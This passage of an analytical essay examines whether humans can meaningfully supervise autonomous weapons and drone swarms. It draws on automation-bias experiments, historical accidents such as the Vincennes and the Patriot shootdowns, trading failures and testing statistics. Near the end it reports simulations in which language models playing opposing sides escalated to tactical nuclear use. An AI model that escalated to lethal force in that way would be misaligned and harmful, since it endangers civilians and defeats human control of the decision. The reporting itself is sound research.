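Seven drones is the maximum, because this assumes that the operator never rests and the drones need help one at a time. If all seven need help at once, the last waits two minutes, during which a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.8 kilometres.

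Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 13. But operators can also shorten interactions by checking less carefully. At one second per drone, the formula gives a fan-out of 121, although the operator would hardly be supervising any of the drones.

Laboratory experiments have produced roughly similar numbers. In a 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, twelve people ran one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They controlled the drones manually, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. They performed clearly better when approving proposals than with either alternative. This counts against the claim that approval only slows a system down, though four drones is a light load. In a 2007 study of people redirecting simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight, Cummings and Guerlain found that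 operators could handle up to 12 missiles but did worse with 16.

Field trials show why designers keep returning tasks to humans. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots that explored underground spaces in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The engineers had planned for very little human involvement. At the first event, the single supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, and the engineers later added ways to direct the robots by hand. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until a better interface reduced it.

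DARPA tried much larger numbers in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to deploy 250 ground and air vehicles together. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment that tested whether one operator could command more than 150. On another team, Julie Adams and colleagues measured the workload of a person commanding 100 robots. The workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) examines how robots blocked each other and failed to complete their assignments, a problem that more operators would not necessarily solve.

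One person can command 100 robots by giving orders to groups, such as "surround that building", but approving individual targets doesn't scale the same way. If each of 100 drones finds a possible target every ten minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, the drones create 2,000 seconds of checking every 600 seconds. That is more than three people can do, though four could just about manage if the requests arrived evenly.

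Swarms in combat are still small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and sometimes with up to eight. UNIAN's more recent Ukrainian-language report *У НАТО заговорили про рої дронів під керуванням ШІ* quotes a NATO general as saying that Ukraine is experimenting with AI-guided swarms under one controller, but only on a limited scale. The general expects that allied armies will have to adapt to swarms of thousands of drones within five years.

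For now, the worst shortage is of skilled drone pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with onboard guidance in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying takes extensive practice. Onboard guidance therefore eases the shortage, and a person still chooses the target.

### The British and NATO debate

After a drone conference in Riga in May 2026, Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces "must have the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with the existing policy of "context-appropriate human involvement".

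The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay by Michael Carey, calls the minister's position contradictory. That is right if the first half means that a person must approve every attack, but the position makes sense if approval is the default and a commander may switch it off, as the captain of a ship with a Phalanx can. The rule would then depend on what counts as "when required", which Carns left open. If a jammed link is enough, an enemy could trigger the exception by jamming the link.

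Britain has not formally dropped human involvement since then. After a change of prime minister, War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes the government expanding military AI through agreements with Ukraine and the United States. But the defence minister Luke Pollard has repeated the existing wording, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Britain has also joined a UN consensus to prepare a document on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and the UN talks will consider whether that document should be legally binding. In October, the Foreign Office promised to work with NATO allies on responsible use, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), but did not mention who should choose targets.

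NATO members are having a similar argument, but the alliance's plan for its eastern border keeps people in charge of targets. The plan would connect thousands of drones, sensors and satellites from northern Finland to the Black Sea. Ben Schiff, a US Army major who works on its data network, says that people will decide what a drone does but need not pilot it, because "we don't have a million pilots". Știrile ProTV's *Politico* carries the remark in Romanian. Automating the flying deals with the shortage of pilots, but people still couldn't choose targets over the network if jamming cut it off.

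### Keeping the link, and the power to recall

Carey argues that approving each attack requires a link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. But a fibre-optic drone keeps its link despite radio jamming, because the signal travels through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone. The cable's length limits the drone's range, its spool adds weight, and, as Horowitz points out in Schneider's interview, somebody may cut it.

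Better radios also help. CSIS describes tests in 2024 of the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that resisted jamming with stronger signals and frequent changes of frequency. It passed a test against seven powerful jammers, then flew 95 kilometres beyond the front and sent back the position of a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets struck. The V-BAT also carried software for navigating autonomously without satellites, which helped get information to people who could then decide whether to attack. However, an army can't afford to put equipment like this on every disposable drone.

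Carey accepts that fibre-optic links work and that approval remains possible where jamming is light. Elsewhere, he proposes that commanders load limits on place and time before launch, so that the limits still apply when the link fails.

Limits like these can't reflect information that arrives after launch. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck and a scout then reports prisoners inside. If the radio link has failed, the pilot can't steer the drone away, and it carries on towards the truck. Approval at lock-on needs the link only up to that moment, but a supervisor with a veto needs it until impact. Jamming is therefore a stronger objection to human-on-the-loop control than to an approval gate early in the flight.

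On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, the Latvian military also discussed a theory that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility on their own, perhaps after jamming disrupted them. Programming a drone to abort whenever it loses its link lowers this risk, but it also lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming the link.

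## How well do people supervise fast machines?

Supervising a machine is different from controlling one, and in some ways harder. A supervisor with a clear picture, a working radio link and only one machine to watch may still fail to notice that the machine is about to make a mistake.

### Watching and taking over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considers what people still have to do in a chemical plant or cockpit once engineers have automated everything they can. Usually the operator has to watch the equipment and take over when it fails. The main irony is that automation removes the practice people need to do either job well.

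When experienced operators move a chemical process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months only watching may perform like a beginner when the alarm sounds. That makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's clumsy correction. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn this, but a supervisor in an emergency may have only seconds.

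Bainbridge cites laboratory work published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot attend properly for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

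A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating while the aircraft slowed down. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, so that people notice the fault in time.

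Supervision is hardest when a computer took over a decision because it was better at it than people. If it is faster and weighs more information, nobody can check its reasoning as it works, and the supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's task impossible. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant. People who argue that humans are too slow to control a weapon often leave out the second recommendation.

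In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants chose routes in a simulated navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Some made every decision unaided, some watched the program make them all, and others had levels of control in between. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had only been watching understood the situation less well, and this loss was smaller for people who had kept more control. Poorer understanding went with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the poorer understanding was the change from working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

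Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and they use "out of the loop" more broadly than military writers do. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) applies the term even to someone who accepts or rejects a computer's actions, because that person no longer controls the process directly. Military writers would count the same person as in the loop.

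Kaber and Endsley also tried to find a better division of labour. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, with ten levels of automation. In some trials, the computer handed back full control three times without warning, for a minute each time. The students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out, and fewer when the computer also helped with the planning. But they missed the most boxes when they did everything by hand. Later research hasn't settled which level is best. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that few studies have systematically tested whether a medium level of automation keeps people ready to take over, and that their results are mixed.

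If the 1995 result carries over to weapons, it is a stronger objection to supervisors with a veto than to approvers, who at least have to make a decision each time. General O'Shaughnessy's proposed move from humans in the loop to humans on it would then make the human contribution worse, and only the gain in speed could justify it.

### How readily people take a machine's advice

People who approve a machine's proposed actions have a different weakness, called automation bias. They can follow wrong advice, or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust.

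In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

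They changed it 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about a technology become overconfident about it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

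Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. Participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to listen to someone else. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment is better evidence of who takes advice than of how often people take bad advice against their better judgement.

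In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was well tested, while how well it was tested hardly affected the civilians.

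Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, and suggest military education as a possible reason. A simpler possibility is that the cadets held to their answers mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and the earlier study had found that people who did well in practice took less advice. That would still be useful to an army, but it would be a reason to train people in the task itself as well as teach them about AI.

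*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher figures from an experiment on simulated drone strikes. The 135 participants saw a rapid series of eight pictures, each with a symbol marking the place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

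In the first experiment, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, they reversed their answer 67 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65 percent to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from chance.

These participants had nothing to check the robot against, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. They also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not set out to reproduce real military targeting. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score is in much the same position as these participants, but one who can replay the video is better placed.

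Tired people may supervise machines even less well. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an undersea threat-detection experiment, automatic cues gave alert participants no measurable advantage. When tired, participants detected threats as well with the cues as they had when alert, but they became more confident about their false alarms.

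### Is the pair better than its better half?

If people sometimes accept a machine's bad advice and sometimes reject its good advice, adding a person could help or do harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

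On average, a person and a machine working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which statisticians would call small. The gap was 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does. The pairs still did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments tested both cases with the same method. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the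 AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so adding a confidence percentage to the screen may not fix an approval gate.

These findings compare the pair with whichever partner does better alone, so they don't show that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which is how Wilson and colleagues interpret them. Suppose a person and a model together identify birds with 90 percent accuracy. A new model scores 95 percent alone and 92 percent with the person. The person is holding the new model back, but the pair is still more accurate than before.

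The experiments are also very different from combat, and they may give people too little chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers need to build learning into such studies and test its effect, because people need to learn in order to adapt how they work with an AI.

### What a reviewer adds

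Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer stops 40 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. That removes 40 wrong proposals and 45 right ones. Of the 915 that go ahead, 60 (6.6 percent) are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong strikes stopped | Right strikes stopped | Approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
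| Refuses 5% of everything | 5 | 45 | 950 | 10% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 40 | 45 | 915 | 6.6% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 80 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% |

A record of refusals proves little, because a reviewer who refuses 5 percent of all proposals, regardless of whether they are right, may look careful. To measure a reviewer's value, an army has to know how many of the errors the reviewer caught, for example by mixing in test cases with known answers.

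The reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors slightly reduces the number of correct decisions. Without a reviewer, 900 of the 1,000 decisions are right. With one, 895 are right, made up of 855 correct approvals and 40 correct refusals. But the reviewer has also prevented 40 wrong strikes. An experiment that measures only accuracy could therefore rate the reviewer and machine together below the machine alone, although most people would prefer the pair's results if the wrong strikes would have killed civilians.

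The reviewer's refusals are worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than about 1.1 times (45/40) as much harm as a missed one. That is easily true for a strike that can wait until tomorrow, but it may not be true for a shot at an incoming missile.

A human check can contribute less as the machine improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same reviewer stops four of them and about 50 of the right ones, or about 12 good strikes for each bad one. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the errors, because rare errors are harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed more bad advice from automation that was consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied.

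The number of reviews also matters. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take more than five and a half hours, while Bainbridge thought people could watch an uneventful display for only half an hour. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person American unit using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If software lets an army propose ten times as many strikes at the same error rate, a reviewer who used to approve 60 bad strikes will approve 600.

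### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up. One also reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That operator had probably left the equipment aimed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft there. The investigators thought that stress might have played a major part, along with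 the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

According to the inquiry, the Aegis computer supplied correct measurements, and people had to work out what they meant. The large screens in front of the commanders didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its output, making this a case of algorithm aversion.

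Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. In one of the Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

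The British inquiry found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. Most of the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

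Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as combined failures of people and machines that began with an automated aid's error and got worse because crews used the automatic settings by default. A 2005 Defense Science Board review noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in airspace covered by some 60 Patriot units, so even a very unlikely error had millions of chances to occur.

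Telling the Vincennes crew to trust their computer more might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot operators needed to trust theirs less to spare the Tornado. Neither group had a good way to check whether the computer was right in the case before them. Removing the need for human approval would not have helped the Tornado, since the software had already classified it as a target. In the Vincennes case, the result would have depended on the firing rules. A rule that excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared the airliner, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

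### The allegations about Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Tsagas, 2025) traces the main allegations about it to an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Sources alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The sources said that officers didn't have to examine the underlying intelligence.

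The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people the army could attack. The army said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Relying on later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong and that the important choice was how much certainty commanders required before an attack. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The sources described what they had done, while the army partly described what its rules required, so both accounts could be partly true.

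If the allegation is accurate, more time alone would not have helped the reviewers much. Checking that a target is male catches the machine's mistake when it has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited a militant's phone. A longer look at the same entry wouldn't reveal either of those errors. The reviewer would need the intelligence behind the entry, or a source the software hadn't used.

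ARI has similar doubts about the American campaign against Iran in 2026, which included a strike on a school in Minab, because it is unclear whether analysts could assess the AI's recommendations. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. In the aircraft experiments, people had seven or ten seconds to compare a picture with three features, and many were close to guessing. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is too short to consult a second source.

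### When reviewers catch mistakes

Supporters of human approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it comes from badly designed jobs. The birdwatchers in the meta-analysis had knowledge the AI lacked, and the two together were right 90 percent of the time. Stanislav Petrov also had his own reason to doubt the Soviet satellites' warning.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose case studies include Army and Navy air defence, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that better training, design and procedures can reduce the problem. Bainbridge's suggestions included letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She also pointed out that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them at a pace and by a method that people can follow, even if a faster method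 exists.

Critics of approval gates can fairly answer that armies buy these systems to save time and staff, so they may not want to use what they save on slower reviews. That is a good reason to doubt that a particular army will supervise its machines well, but it doesn't show that supervision can't work. If an army won't commit the time and staff for a proper review, there is also reason to doubt how carefully it will test a machine that works without one.

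A second American warship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner that the Vincennes shot down. Its captain, David Carlson, was not fighting gunboats and had the time and information to judge the aircraft correctly. He concluded that it was not a threat because of its course, the absence of any attack radar and the limited ability of an F-14 to harm a ship. However, the decision to fire belonged to the captain of the Vincennes.

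## How do closed loops fail when no one approves each action?

A loop with no human step acts, measures the result and acts again without a pause for anyone to reconsider, whereas an officer who approves one strike by mistake has a chance to think again before the next. If the loop's first measurement was wrong, the next may make the mistake look like a success.

### Errors that confirm themselves

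Suppose someone broadcasts a false navigation signal that makes a hovering drone's software place it 50 metres west of its true position. The controller flies the drone east to close the gap between the estimated position and the chosen one. Once the drone is 50 metres east of where it should be, the estimate matches the chosen position, and the feedback loop, working as designed, measures zero error.

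A wrong classification can grow in a similar way. Suppose air-defence software gives an approaching aircraft a 20 percent chance of being hostile, and a badly set threshold lets it fire. The pilot swerves. In the data that engineers used to build the software, hostile aircraft swerved five times as often as civilian ones, so the software multiplies the odds by five:

new odds = old odds × 5

A closed loop can fail by treating reactions to its own actions as evidence. Suppose an automated gun starts with a 20 percent estimate that an aircraft is hostile, and treats a swerve as five times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. The gun fires, the pilot swerves, and the estimate rises to 56 percent. It rises to 86 percent after a second burst and swerve, and to 97 percent after a third. The estimate should have stayed at 20 percent, because any pilot swerves under fire. Soldiers at a checkpoint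 make the same mistake when they fire a warning shot and take the driver's panic for an attack. Engineers can program the machine to discount reactions to its own actions, but only if they anticipate the problem.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

Older weapons such as Aegis and Patriot follow if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident. Software that learns from examples fails differently. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do worse on pictures of Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. It might still report high confidence. Many classifiers divide a total confidence of 100 percent among a fixed set of labels, so one trained to label only tanks, trucks and cars has to label a combine harvester as one of the three. A rule such as "fire only above 95 percent confidence" therefore gives little protection in unfamiliar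 places.

An enemy will deliberately present the system with unfamiliar scenes, using decoys to cause false detections and camouflage or an altered appearance to hide what is really there. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines spent six days walking around a robot so that engineers could train it to detect people. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, though a human guard would have seen the box moving.

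Decoys fool people too, but a soldier who spots one can warn the whole unit by radio, while engineers may need days to retrain software. Once they finish, every machine gets the correction at once.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out two further problems that would arise with weapons that keep learning in the field. An enemy could distort the data they learn from, and test results from before the battle would describe software that has since changed. None of the recent autonomous attacks the article cites from Ukraine involved a weapon of this kind.

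### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A machine can also fail when no enemy is present and the scene is familiar. The best-measured example comes from the stock market, where computers record every trade.

Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how the program failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

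The servers still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares bought for each customer and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had switched on the old function.

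On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old code. The code kept sending small orders to fill them, even after the customers had received their shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled, but it didn't send this information to the old code. The loop was therefore open, and it had no timer to stop it.

In about 45 minutes, the program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

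Knight's staff were nominally supervising the system. Before the market opened, it had sent them 97 e-mails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have halted the orders within about a second.

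The staff then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

An approval gate would have helped little here. Nobody can review about 1,500 trades a second, and a reviewer would have approved the 212 original orders because nothing was wrong with them. The SEC thought a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the accident. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

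Software faults have also disrupted military trials. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a test off California in which an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix it, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside control software. As at Knight, one program apparently lacked information that another had.

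### The cost of stopping late

When a supervisor can only stop a machine after it has started to go wrong, the damage depends on three numbers:

wrong actions = machines × time to notice and stop ÷ time between actions

If a machine takes one wrong action every 5 seconds and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to stop it, it takes six wrong actions. Fifty machines with the same fault take 300 if one button stops them all. If the supervisor has to switch them off one by one, at two seconds each, the total rises to about 810.

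A reviewer at an approval gate may do much better. One who has a 40 percent chance of catching each wrong proposal lets through 1.5 on average before catching one, and can then suspect a fault and halt everything. But this average assumes that the chance of catching each proposal is independent of the others. If the fault makes every wrong proposal look convincing in the same way, a reviewer who accepts one will probably accept the next.

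Machines that run copies of the same software can easily share a fault. Suppose soldiers and machines both misjudge one scene in a hundred. If 100 soldiers independently judge different scenes, about one will be wrong. If 100 identical machines all receive the same picture, usually none is wrong, but one time in a hundred they all are. The average number of mistakes is the same, but an army can investigate and correct a single mistake, while 100 simultaneous ones might start a war. Adding a second copy of the software as a check doesn't help, because it makes the same error.

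Real machines see a scene from different angles, so their errors overlap less than in this example. People's errors are also less independent than the example suggests. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, the snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The reports agreed, but they came from tired people on the same smoky mountain, twenty hours into a battle. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. A useful check tends to fail for different reasons from whatever it checks, which can mean adding a machine to check people as well as a person to check machines.

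### The flash crash

Machines can also do great damage together even when each one works correctly. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of a contract that tracks the main US share index fell about 5 percent in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all the loss within half an hour.

A mutual fund had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*. Tying sales to trading volume was reasonable, since a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

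During the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. One fund's selling program responded to the extra trading by selling faster.

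A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can drive up its own sales, because those sales add to the volume. If we ignore all other trading and suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands n times within a minute, each minute's sales are 0.09 × n times the previous minute's. They keep growing if n is above about 11.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every account and found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern when prices fell. Together, these traders and the other short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. All of this could have happened without a malfunction. The fund had once taken five hours to sell a similar amount partly by hand, although market conditions on 6 May were unusually bad.

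An automatic safeguard stopped the fall in prices. The Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could place or cancel orders but not trade. No one approved the pause, and a person would have struggled to order it in time.

But other automatic safeguards made the next stage worse. Many firms' programs shut themselves down because prices were moving so strangely, and staff had to work out whether the data was correct. Some firms switched to manual trading but could handle only a few shares. Stopping was sensible for any one firm, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from where they had been minutes earlier, with a few shares selling for a penny.

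The only comparable evidence on two automated armies reacting to each other comes from simulations. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play opposing sides in invented crises. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. Threats rarely made the other model back down, according to Computer Weekly, and GPT-5.2, which was fairly restrained in open-ended crises, escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the deadline result is worrying because shorter deadlines are the usual reason for automating military decisions, and a war has no equivalent of an exchange that can pause both sides for five seconds.

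### How much testing is enough?

The obvious remedy is to test the machine until it has proved itself. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

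For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So p is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses. At 20 trials a day, that takes just over four years, and strictly they should start again after every software update. The trials must also resemble real use. Even 30,000 runs across one valley provide little evidence of how the weapon will perform in another, or against an enemy who has studied it. Simulators can run far more trials, but they only test for unexpected events that someone thought to include.

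The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the army uses the machine. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, a failure rate of 0.01 percent would mean one wrong strike every ten days, and a rate of 1 percent would mean ten a day.

Advocates of autonomy can fairly reply that nobody has tested human approvers in 30,000 trials either, and the same bound applies to people. This is a reason to measure both human approvers and autonomous systems, and to be careful about any change that lets one undetected fault affect a whole fleet.

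### Field trials, the Pentagon and Anthropic

Published trials of weapons that choose their own targets are tiny by this standard. In January 2026, a drone flying over a Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people had set the mission's limits and that a pilot stood by but didn't intervene. The demonstration shows that the technology can work, but a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

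In tests Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry also reported that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That figure doesn't show how many drones missed or hit the wrong thing, and it is little evidence about choosing targets, since the ministry says people decide when to use the technology.

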